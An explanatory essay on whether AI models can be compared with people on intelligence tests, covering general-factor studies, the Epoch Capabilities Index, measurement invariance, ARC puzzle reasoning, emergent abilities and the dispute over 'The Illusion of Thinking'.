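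Real tests behave much like this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews a century of results and reports that correlations between mental tests are overwhelmingly positive across test batteries and cultures. Psychologists often summarise such results by their first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between people. It typically accounts for 40% to 60% of that variation. In one comparison of independently made batteries, the general factors correlated with each other at above 0.95. The general factor also predicts school results, job performance and health.

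### Thomson's many small abilities

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests can be correlated in this way without any general ability. He supposed that the mind has many small abilities and that each test draws on a sample of them. Two tests are then correlated because their samples overlap.

Suppose there are 1,000 small, unrelated abilities, and each test depends equally on a random 500 of them. Any two tests share about 250 abilities, half of what each measures, so their correlation is about 0.5. In a battery of ten tests, the first principal component would account for about 55% of the variation, as in real batteries. Yet only about one of the 1,000 abilities would affect all ten tests.

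Scores like these cannot show whether Spearman or Thomson was right. Other psychologists have suggested that separate abilities strengthen one another during childhood, which would also make them correlated. Krakauer therefore distinguishes the statistical factor, which is well established, from the theory that a single mental capacity causes it.

The cause makes little difference to a tester who only wants to rank people, since varied batteries will rank them similarly either way, but it matters more when testing a machine. If Spearman was right and the machine has the same general ability as people, it should do fairly well at everything. If Thomson was right, a machine could have half of the small abilities to a superhuman degree and lack the rest. It would then excel at tests that draw mainly on the abilities it has and fail tests that draw on those it lacks.

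### The search for a general factor in AI models

Researchers have looked for a general factor in AI models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two early attempts. In 2023, Burnell and others analysed results from HELM, a collection of language tests, and found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These factors were related, with comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found one general factor and a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

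Most later work has also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one in the largest recent sample, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one in benchmarks created since 2023.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and others (2023) | 29 | HELM | 33% of the shared variation, by the largest of three factors |
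| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* (2026) | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer (2026) | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These percentages are only roughly comparable, partly because batteries with fewer tests give higher percentages. With five tests, the first component would account for at least 20% of the variation even if the tests were unrelated. The studies also covered different models, which the *ADELE technical blog* gives as one of the main reasons some found three factors and others one or two.

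Benchmarks in different fields also rank models in much the same order. Across the 15 benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, the median correlation between rankings was 0.79 for pairs in the same field and 0.68 for pairs in different fields.

Krakauer thinks the general factor has weakened as developers have built models specialised in reasoning. On four benchmarks, the factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish this. The newer models also scored close to full marks on some of these benchmarks, which leaves little variation for any factor to explain. The study of 156 models found a single factor in 2026.

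Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores on five benchmarks and found that most pairs of remainders were negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation that the general factor hides. But the factor gives the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero, which alone would produce an average correlation of around −0.25. The two pairs that remained strongly positive are more interesting. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with coding at 0.53.

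### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues know this is not strictly true, but wanted to see how well the simplest method would work. An earlier measure by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) also assumed a link between performance and the computing used in training, an assumption Ho and colleagues do not need.

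Their formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. This is the same S-shaped curve that Zhou and colleagues used for ability profiles, but with one ability for everything. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores.

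This lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, and one model scores 88% on the first and 12% on the second. Its capability is then 2 units above the first benchmark's difficulty and 2 below the second's, so the second is 4 units harder. Another model that took only the second benchmark and scored 50% must be 2 units more capable than the first model. Ho and colleagues linked 179 models and 38 benchmarks this way, although they had scores for only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

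The scale's zero point and unit are both arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so the formula predicts the same scores. Doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every α also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark, to zero, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI chose a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

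Percentage differences between scores on this index are not meaningful, as with IQ scores. GPT-5's score is about 15% higher than Claude's on the published index, but at least a third higher on the original scale. Epoch AI intends a ten-point step to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, though this depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on Epoch AI's scale, 169 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 had 166. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it later that month. A model's score can change even when it has no new results, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale as it adds data.

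Ho and colleagues found that the index also predicts a different kind of measure, METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete half the time. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 75% for scores on one science benchmark. However, the index still depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight.

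### Differences that one number hides

Besides the general factor, Epoch AI found a second, much smaller component in its benchmark data. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models from Anthropic. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. The component was barely larger than those that appear in random data, so this grouping by developer is better evidence for it than its size.

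Specialisation of this kind can change the order of the leading models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index. Astra scored a record 170 on a version of the index restricted to mathematics, but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A factor that explains most of the variation among models of very different strength can still be a poor guide to which of two closely matched models is better at a particular job.

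Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compared model rankings on the ARC-AGI puzzles with those on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The rankings differed considerably. This shows that puzzle scores do not reliably predict which models users prefer, but it is weaker evidence against a common ability, because users may reward a friendly tone or a clear layout, and many models of the time scored so low on the harder puzzles that small differences meant little.

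Dhar and colleagues recommend measuring a model's average performance across a wide range of tasks, without assuming that one underlying property explains its success. Thomson would have had no objection. But the average depends on how often each task occurs in the range, so the tester still has to choose how much weight to give each task.

### Why the scores of AI models rise together

Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose half the models in a study are old and half are new, and the new ones score 40 points higher on average in both coding and biology. Within each generation, the two scores are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 5 points. Across all the models, the correlation is still 0.94. A tester would find a strong general factor, even though coding scores would not help predict which of the new models are better at biology.

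To check whether progress over time explains the general factor, Krakauer removed the steady rise in scores. The factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, so progress explains some of the factor but not most of it.

Size and training data could explain much of the rest. In the 2023 study by Burnell and others, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters (its adjustable values). Models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and a developer that gathers more and better text will probably improve its models' results in many subjects at once.

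Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, every ability needs separate work, but customers want all of them, so developers pay for that work. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, just as human test scores would under Spearman's and Thomson's theories.

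If the contingent explanation is right, the general factor partly reflects what developers chose to work on, and it could weaken if they chose differently. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for this explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become equally exceptional at mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence.

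### Two strong factors and opposite strengths

These studies do not show that the general factor in models is the same as the one in people. Unlike people, models differ in their number of parameters, and developers can adjust them between tests to raise their scores on the next one. Even if both groups had an equally strong factor, that would not settle which group was more intelligent. In the following invented example, three people and three machines take two tests.

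| | Knowledge | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 20 | 70 |
| Person B | 30 | 80 |
| Person C | 40 | 90 |
| Machine X | 70 | 20 |
| Machine Y | 80 | 30 |
| Machine Z | 90 | 40 |

Among the people, the two tests have a correlation of 1, so a single factor explains all the variation, and the ranking is C, B, A however the tests are weighted. The same is true of the machines, which rank Z, Y, X. But across all six, the correlation is −0.81, because the people score higher on average on one test and the machines on the other.

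With equal weights, the people and the machines both average 55. The worst machine beats the best person if knowledge carries more than 70% of the weight, and the worst person beats the best machine if it carries less than 30%. The choice of tasks doesn't affect comparisons within either group, but it decides the comparison between them.

A rule learned from one group also fails for the other. Each person scores 50 points higher on pictures than on knowledge. Someone who had seen only the people's scores would therefore expect Machine Y, which scores 80 on knowledge, to score 130 on pictures, but it scores 30.

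Real data show a milder version of this. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds nine human groups, ranging from average people to committees of experts, to the models. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles but close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single index cannot reproduce both patterns. When the Policy Lab put people and models on one scale, it left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, and this omission favoured the models.

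They then kept all the benchmarks and fitted four abilities instead of one, which predicted held-back scores far better. By late August 2026, the best models had passed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning. They had probably passed the average person in fluid intelligence, but not the experts. The fluid intelligence estimate is uncertain, because the researchers had only 6% of the possible scores, and in four of their ten runs the best models were still below the average person. The estimate also predates GPT-6.2 Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-2, one of the benchmarks it mainly depends on.

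### What a common factor allows testers to conclude

The general factor in AI models justifies ranking them, at least when their scores are far apart. A model that does much better than another on ten varied benchmarks will probably also do better on an eleventh. A developer or customer can use this pattern without knowing whether it comes from one underlying ability or many separate improvements.

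To rank a model against a person, a tester has to give both the same tasks and then check for measurement invariance, meaning that the same score reflects the same ability in each. If one does at least as well on every task and better on some, the tester can rank them on those tasks without a general factor. If each does better on different tasks, the ranking depends on how much weight each task gets, and finding a general factor among models and another among people does not determine those weights.

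The index also cannot show whether a model is good enough to do a person's job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index.

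## Whether the same score shows the same ability

A person and a machine can get the same score on a test by doing quite different things. Sanghi and Dowe's *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (2003) describes an early example, a program that scored above 100, the human average, on eight of 12 IQ tests. The program had about 960 lines of Perl code and a list of 25,143 words. It was a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester.

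The program identified the type of question by looking for keywords. If a question contained "what" and "number" and then a row of digits, the program treated it as a number series. It tried the rules that IQ tests use most often, such as adding the same amount each time, multiplying by the same amount, or adding the previous two numbers. Given 7, 10, 13, 16, it would find that each number was three more than the last and answer 19. Another common question asks for letters that complete one word and start another, as in "wi _ _ nt". The program searched its word list until it found letters that completed both words, such as "se" for "wise" and "sent".

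Sanghi and Dowe's program could not attempt most other types of question, including picture, direction and odd-one-out questions. For these, they gave it the average score for guessing, such as a quarter of a mark on a question with four options.

| Test | Program's IQ | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| A.C.E. test | 108 | 100 |
| Eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck | 95 to 112.5 | 90–110 |
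| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
| A test from Norway | 60 | 100 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 | 80–120 |
| Average of all 12 | 96.3 | 92–108 |

Someone who scores 108 on one IQ test will usually score fairly close to that on another. Sanghi and Dowe's program had scores ranging from 59 to 112.5, a gap of more than three and a half standard deviations. It did well on tests with a lot of mathematics and logic and badly on those that relied on language and general knowledge. Sanghi and Dowe also had to retype most of the questions in a form the program could read, and a small change of wording could make it fail. A score of 108 would therefore let us predict things about a person that would be false of the program.

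### Detterman's challenge to machines

In 2011, Detterman challenged AI researchers to have their systems take IQ tests. He was thinking first of Watson, the IBM program that had just won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and offered to develop a new battery with the editorial board of the journal *Intelligence* to give the machine "an actual IQ score". He doubted that anyone would accept soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that the Perl program had in effect met the challenge eight years earlier. It arguably met only the easier level, at which programmers know the types of question in advance, although it had also passed tests that were new to it.

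Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agreed that psychologists could easily put together a battery that the average person would pass and the program would fail. But programmers would improve the program, and the psychologists would need a new battery. Websites have the same problem with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters and similar puzzles that they use to keep out automated visitors. A CAPTCHA separates people from current machines, but nobody thinks reading distorted letters is a good measure of intelligence.

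Dowe and Hernández-Orallo showed that it would not help to choose instead the questions that correlate most strongly with the general factor in people, because how well a question reveals general ability in people did not indicate what it revealed about a machine. Computers were good at both arithmetic, which has a fairly low correlation with the general factor, and completing a series, which has a very high one. They were bad at reading distorted letters, which presumably has a very low correlation.

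Hernández-Orallo had run into this problem with his own test. In the 1990s he and a colleague wrote series questions whose difficulty they could calculate, roughly as the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates the series. People's results correlated strongly with their IQ scores, so the test seemed to measure something important. But the Perl program later scored slightly higher than people on it.

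### People against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues tried a test that assumed less about the test-taker. They based it on the same theory as Legg and Hutter's measure, which judges an agent by the rewards it earns in many environments. Each environment was a set of three to nine connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around in repeating patterns, and Good left positive rewards and Evil negative ones in the cells they visited. The player also moved from cell to cell, collecting rewards between −1 and 1, and had to work out which character was which. Moving at random would earn an average of 0.

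The researchers gave this test to 20 students and staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50, and to Q-learning, a standard program that learns from rewards which action is best in each situation. Each test had 350 moves over seven rounds. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols (there was no skull and crossbones for Evil), while the program received a description of what each cell contained.

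Q-learning earned an average of 0.259 and people earned 0.237, not a significant difference. With only 20 people, this does not prove that the two were equal. The study's statistics imply that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a lead of about 0.05 for people to a lead of about 0.09 for Q-learning. The researchers had also tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning in similar environments and kept the best. People did not have this advantage, but they could use what they had learned in earlier rounds.

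Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the scores did not reflect the real difference between it and people. They thought a test could be valid for people and for machines separately but useless for placing both on one scale.

This conclusion assumes that people are much more intelligent than Q-learning. A supporter of the measure could instead accept that the two are equally intelligent. But the people in the study could also hold a conversation or learn a card game from a few sentences of instructions, and the program could do neither. It is more likely that the test left out most of what people are good at. The researchers suspected this too, and blamed the rule that gives simple environments the most weight. Good and Evil repeated their patterns whatever the player did, so social skill and knowledge built up over time were of little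 use.

### Measurement invariance

These tests lacked measurement invariance. A test has this property if test-takers with the same ability get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists check for it when they compare people of different ages or sexes. *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age*, which examines a well-known intelligence test for children, explains that a test without this property may need separate norms for each group.

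A common way to check is to assume that, for each question or test,

score = a + b × ability + chance error.

Here a is the average score of someone whose ability is zero on the scale, and b is how much the score rises with each unit of ability. If a and b are the same in both groups, equal average scores show equal average ability. If only b is the same, a ten-point gap within either group reflects the same difference in ability, but a score of 70 in one group may not reflect the same ability as a 70 in the other.

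Suppose a test has 20 reasoning puzzles. The people taking it have never seen the puzzles and must reason, so someone who can solve 70% of such puzzles gets 14 right. An AI system's training data included 13 of the puzzles, and the system reproduces those answers. It can solve only one in seven unfamiliar puzzles, so it gets one of the remaining seven right and also scores 14. If a tester then writes 20 new puzzles, the person will again get about 14, but the system will get about three.

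In this example, a person's expected percentage is the percentage of new puzzles they can solve, so a is 0 and b is 1. For a system that recalls 65% of the answers, a is 65 and b is 0.35. The test still ranks people correctly by reasoning ability, and it ranks AI systems correctly if they have all seen the same puzzles. It misleads only when someone compares a person with a system, so a tester who validated the test on each group separately would not notice the problem.

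Testers can look for such problems by checking whether the same questions are hard for both groups. In the example, the 13 leaked puzzles would be as hard as the other seven for people, but far easier for the system. For real language models, the order of difficulty only partly matches the human one. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews studies in which models often preserved much of the human order, but the degree varied widely between subjects and tests. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) tested 18 models as stand-ins for the people who try out new questions for test makers, and found none reliable enough.

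According to *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), a valid comparison between populations requires measurement invariance, meaning that the test measures the same thing in the same way in each population. The paper reports that a personality test did not meet this requirement when given to people and language models. Without measurement invariance, equal scores don't establish equal ability, but a tester can still report that a system answered more of the test's questions correctly than people did. Someone who only needs those questions answered may not care how the system does it.

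### Telling people and agents apart by their behaviour

Even when a person and an AI get the same score, a record of how each worked through the task may show differences. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI agents 30 short tasks, most of them from cognitive psychology. They kept the results of 97 people and collected 50 runs each from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents used the same web pages as the people, but received each page as a screenshot and replied with an action, such as clicking a particular spot.

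For each task, the researchers recorded an overall result and several measures of how the person or agent reached it. In one task, players choose cards from four decks that carry different risks. The result is how well they do, and the other measures include how often they return to a deck after a win and how often they leave one after a loss. In a picture-selection CAPTCHA, the measures include the order of the clicks.

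On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' results did not differ significantly from people's. The researchers then trained a program to tell people and agents apart. Given one person and one agent on one of these 13 tasks, it would rank the person as more likely to be human 88% of the time using the measures of behaviour, but only 55% of the time using the results alone. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

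These figures show that the agents worked differently from people, but not that they had different abilities. The program had several measures of behaviour but only one result to work with, so it would probably have done better with behaviour in any case. Some of the differences may come from the software that turned an agent's reply into a click. A similar program could probably tell touch typists from people who type with two fingers, although both may spell equally well. Three of the four researchers work for a company called Proof of Human, and a reliable way of recognising machines is useful whether or not it reveals anything about intelligence.

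They also tried to make models behave more like people. On three of the tasks, a second detection program classified GPT-5 as human in about 8% of runs and never classified Gemini or Claude as human. It classified Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on more than 10 million human choices, as human 44% of the time. Rmus and colleagues then trained models directly to match the human measures of behaviour on a task, and these passed as human 66% of the time on average. The figure fell to 39% on measures left out of the training and to 20% on a different task. A model can therefore match known measures of human behaviour on a task without working as people do in general, so matching behaviour on one task does not prove the same ability either.

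### Whether models find the intended rule

A more direct approach is to ask for the reasoning along with the answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 format. Each puzzle involves a basic idea such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Models had to fill in the final grid and state the rule in words. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of people who had done the same puzzles in an earlier study.

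OpenAI's o3 completed up to 77% of the grids correctly when given them as text, with a number for each colour, while people completed 73% from pictures. The researchers sorted the rules given with the answers into three groups: rules the designers intended, other rules that fitted the examples, and rules that did not fit them. When o3 could also run computer code, about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule from the second or third group, compared with about 7% of people's correct grids, or 9% after excluding the many human rules that nobody could classify.

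In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects, and a person wrote exactly that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer in the final grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to list the least common colours by number and take the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. A tester looking only at the grids would have credited Claude with solving the puzzle, although its rule had nothing to do with the middle.

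The rules also help predict which grids will be wrong. The percentages that Beger and colleagues report make it possible to work out how often each model filled in the grid correctly after stating each kind of rule:

| Model (text, with code) | Correct after stating the intended rule | Correct after stating another rule that fitted the examples |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 54% |
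| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 36% |

Part of this gap may arise because harder puzzles lead models to both odd rules and mistakes. The designers also decided which grid counted as correct, so a model loses marks wherever its rule gives a different answer from theirs, even if its rule fits the examples equally well. But the designers chose rules that people find natural, and the difference can matter to someone who wants an AI system to continue a pattern the way a person would.

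People saw coloured pictures, so they could not have used the colour numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take similar shortcuts if they worked from grids of digits. Nobody has tested this, so the comparison may exaggerate how differently people and models reason. To test whether a later model, GPT-5.2, depended on the digits, the researchers replaced them with symbols such as "&" and "#", which leaves every puzzle logically the same. The model's score on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell from about 79% to 65%. The researchers think it had become too used to the standard digits during training.

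Scores can also make a model look worse than it is. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, it completed only 29% of the grids but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. Gemini completed 6% and stated the intended rule for 24%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid in a picture, so they could understand the rule and still get the grid wrong. A tester who looked only at the score would mistake this partly visual weakness for an inability to reason.

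### Using one rule in several ways

Someone who understands a rule can usually do more with it than solve one puzzle. *PotARCin* therefore tests each ARC-AGI-1 rule in five ways. The model must write a program that carries out the rule, decide which of five new examples follow it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a final grid to a possible starting grid. Five models solved 63% to 89% of the original puzzles but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of them. They passed all five tests on 1% to 8% of 50 new puzzles.

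Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. The study also has no proper human comparison, and most people would fail the first test because they cannot write a program. It is more useful for comparing models with one another, and it shows that even two language models with similar scores can have different abilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar scores on the original puzzles, but Gemini passed all five tests about 21 percentage points more often. Kimi K2.5 did worse than MiniMax M2.5 on the original puzzles (63% against 73%) but passed all five tests nearly twice as often.

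The models also made mistakes on puzzles for which they had written a correct program. Most of these wrong answers contradicted the program, which shows that the models had often found the rule but failed to apply it.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency by giving models ten final grids for each rule instead of one. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, completed 63% of all the grids correctly. It got all ten grids right for 23% of the rules and at least one right for 93%. The figure for all ten would have been about 63% if the model had either fully understood or completely missed each rule, and about 1% if it had had the same independent chance of success on every grid. This suggests that it often found a rule that worked in some cases but not in others, or applied the right rule unreliably.

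Mondorf and colleagues also found evidence that the model represents some general ideas. They compared its internal activity, after it had read the examples, on puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and on puzzles that required different ones. The activity was more alike for the same operation in up to 73% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. The figure was still about 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked similar. They did not show that the model uses these representations to find its answers, but a model that had only memorised surface details would be unlikely to show this pattern.

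Three examples may also be too few to settle on the right rule. When the researchers trained a much smaller network on three examples of each rule, it got all ten grids right for only 2% of the rules. With 24 examples, the figure rose to 58%, which was better than any of the large models did with three. The low score was a poor guide to what the network could learn, because it partly reflected how few examples the network was given.

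### When a different route matters

Many people would say that how a system gets its results doesn't matter if the results are good, just as we rely on a colleague's arithmetic without asking how their brain works. For some work they are right. If a computer has checked every line of a mathematical proof, the proof is no less reliable because it was found in a way no mathematician would recognise. Beger and colleagues also accept that unfamiliar reasoning can help in science, for example in finding new patterns in protein sequences.

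The reply is weaker when nobody can check each result. A child who has memorised the multiplication tables up to 12 and a child who has learned long multiplication will both get full marks on a test of those tables, but only the second can work out 37 × 46. A pocket calculator can do it too. Its method differs from long multiplication at least as much as memorising does, but it gives the right answer for any numbers that fit on the screen, so for most purposes the difference doesn't matter.

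A system's method predicts failure when it gives right answers on the test but wrong ones on the tasks people will later use the system for. How much the method differs from human thinking matters much less. "Strange" intelligence, in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's sense, need not be unreliable, but it is harder to guess where a strange system will fail because we are used to predicting mistakes from our own. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) treats whether a language model reasons or only seems to as a practical question, since the answer affects what people can trust it to do and how closely they need to supervise it.

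A high score on enough new problems can alone rule out some poor methods. In Beger and colleagues' data, o3 completed the grid correctly only 55% of the time when it used an unintended rule. If the same were true of GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, it could have used such rules on at most about 9% of the puzzles, even if they caused all its errors. This is only a rough estimate, because the 55% comes from an older model and easier puzzles. Still, it suggests that Beger and colleagues' findings about o3 may not apply to the best models of late 2026, at least on puzzles of this kind.

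A tester can check whether a person and a system with the same score use equally reliable methods by adding questions on which a good method and a likely shortcut would give different answers. In the puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, for example, the tester could make those two objects the largest in the grid. Anyone who understood the rule would still remove them, but Gemini's method of sorting by size would remove the wrong ones.

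## When a score of zero shows that an ability is absent

A system that scores zero may lack the ability completely, or it may have a little that the test did not detect.

A system can score zero by chance. If it has a 3% chance of success on each try, it will fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048. At the usual 95% confidence level, 100 failures rule out success rates above about 3%, but not lower ones. In general, n failures in a row are compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 3/n. This limit falls to 0.3% after 1,000 failures, but it never reaches zero.

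A very hard test can also hide an ability. If a high-jump bar were set at three metres, an Olympic high jumper and a toddler would both score zero. Testers call this a floor effect. But on a multiple-choice test with four options, someone who knows nothing will score about 25% by guessing. A zero on a long test like this would suggest that the person knew the answers and avoided them.

### All-or-nothing scoring

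Many tasks have several steps, and testers often give credit only if the final answer is completely right. If a system gets each step right with independent probability p, its chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | Almost 0% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

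A system whose accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 99% goes from completing 1% of 20-step tasks to completing 82%. Someone who saw only the completion rates might think it had gained a new ability.

In the early 2020s, researchers reported many "emergent abilities", which small language models seemed to lack and larger ones suddenly had. Schaeffer and others argued in 2023 that the suddenness might come from the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that exact-match scores jumped, while the probability that models gave to the correct tokens (words or parts of words) rose smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses a simple formula to show how this can happen. Suppose a model's underlying score rises steadily with the logarithm of its size, but the test reports a pass only above a threshold. The reported result then jumps from 0 to 1 when the model has improved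 only slightly.

Scoring does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions throughout their training. Two smooth measures, including the probability of the correct choice, still began to improve only after the models had become good enough at predicting text. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared networks that had learned addition from different random starting points. Even on a smooth measure of error, the networks fell into separate clusters.

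*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also disputes the cut-off that Schaeffer and others used for what counted as a jump. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would not have met it. An early zero can therefore reflect a real lack of ability, but a tester has to check partial credit or some other smooth measure to find out.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

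In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported scores of zero that many people took as proof that AI systems cannot reason. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that come in many sizes. In the best-known, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

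Shojaee and colleagues ran each puzzle 25 times per model at each size. The models had to list every move, and a single illegal move meant failure. Every reasoning model did well on small puzzles and scored about zero on larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, scores began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size where scores collapsed, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle made hardly any difference.

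*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that soon followed and was largely written by the AI model Claude Opus, argued that the test had produced the zeros. A list of moves takes about 10 tokens per move, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens cannot write out a solution for more than about 13 disks. In another puzzle, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the models lost marks for failing.

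Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed them, along with the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the output limit cannot explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list of moves needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models stopped early to avoid a long answer, as some had written they would. Shojaee and colleagues found, however, that the first wrong move with eight disks usually came around move 40, so those models had made a mistake whether or not they would also have stopped early.

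Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all succeeded, though there were too few trials for firm conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models had probably seen such programs in training. The result shows that the models could state a correct method, but not that they could carry out each step themselves.

Small errors add up over the 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle, but they only partly explain the zeros. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. If its success rate was 95%, and its accuracy per move stayed the same on larger puzzles, it should have solved the eight-disk puzzle about 66% of the time. It did far worse, so its accuracy per move must have fallen as the number of disks grew. Yet a model that makes about 40 correct moves before its first mistake clearly has some of the ability,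 and partial credit for those moves would have given it a score of about 15%.

One of the zeros depended on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a temperature of zero, DeepSeek-R1 never solved the eight-disk puzzle, but at a higher temperature it succeeded in 18.2% of attempts. In a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, the same change meant that its accuracy collapsed at 30 blocks instead of 4.

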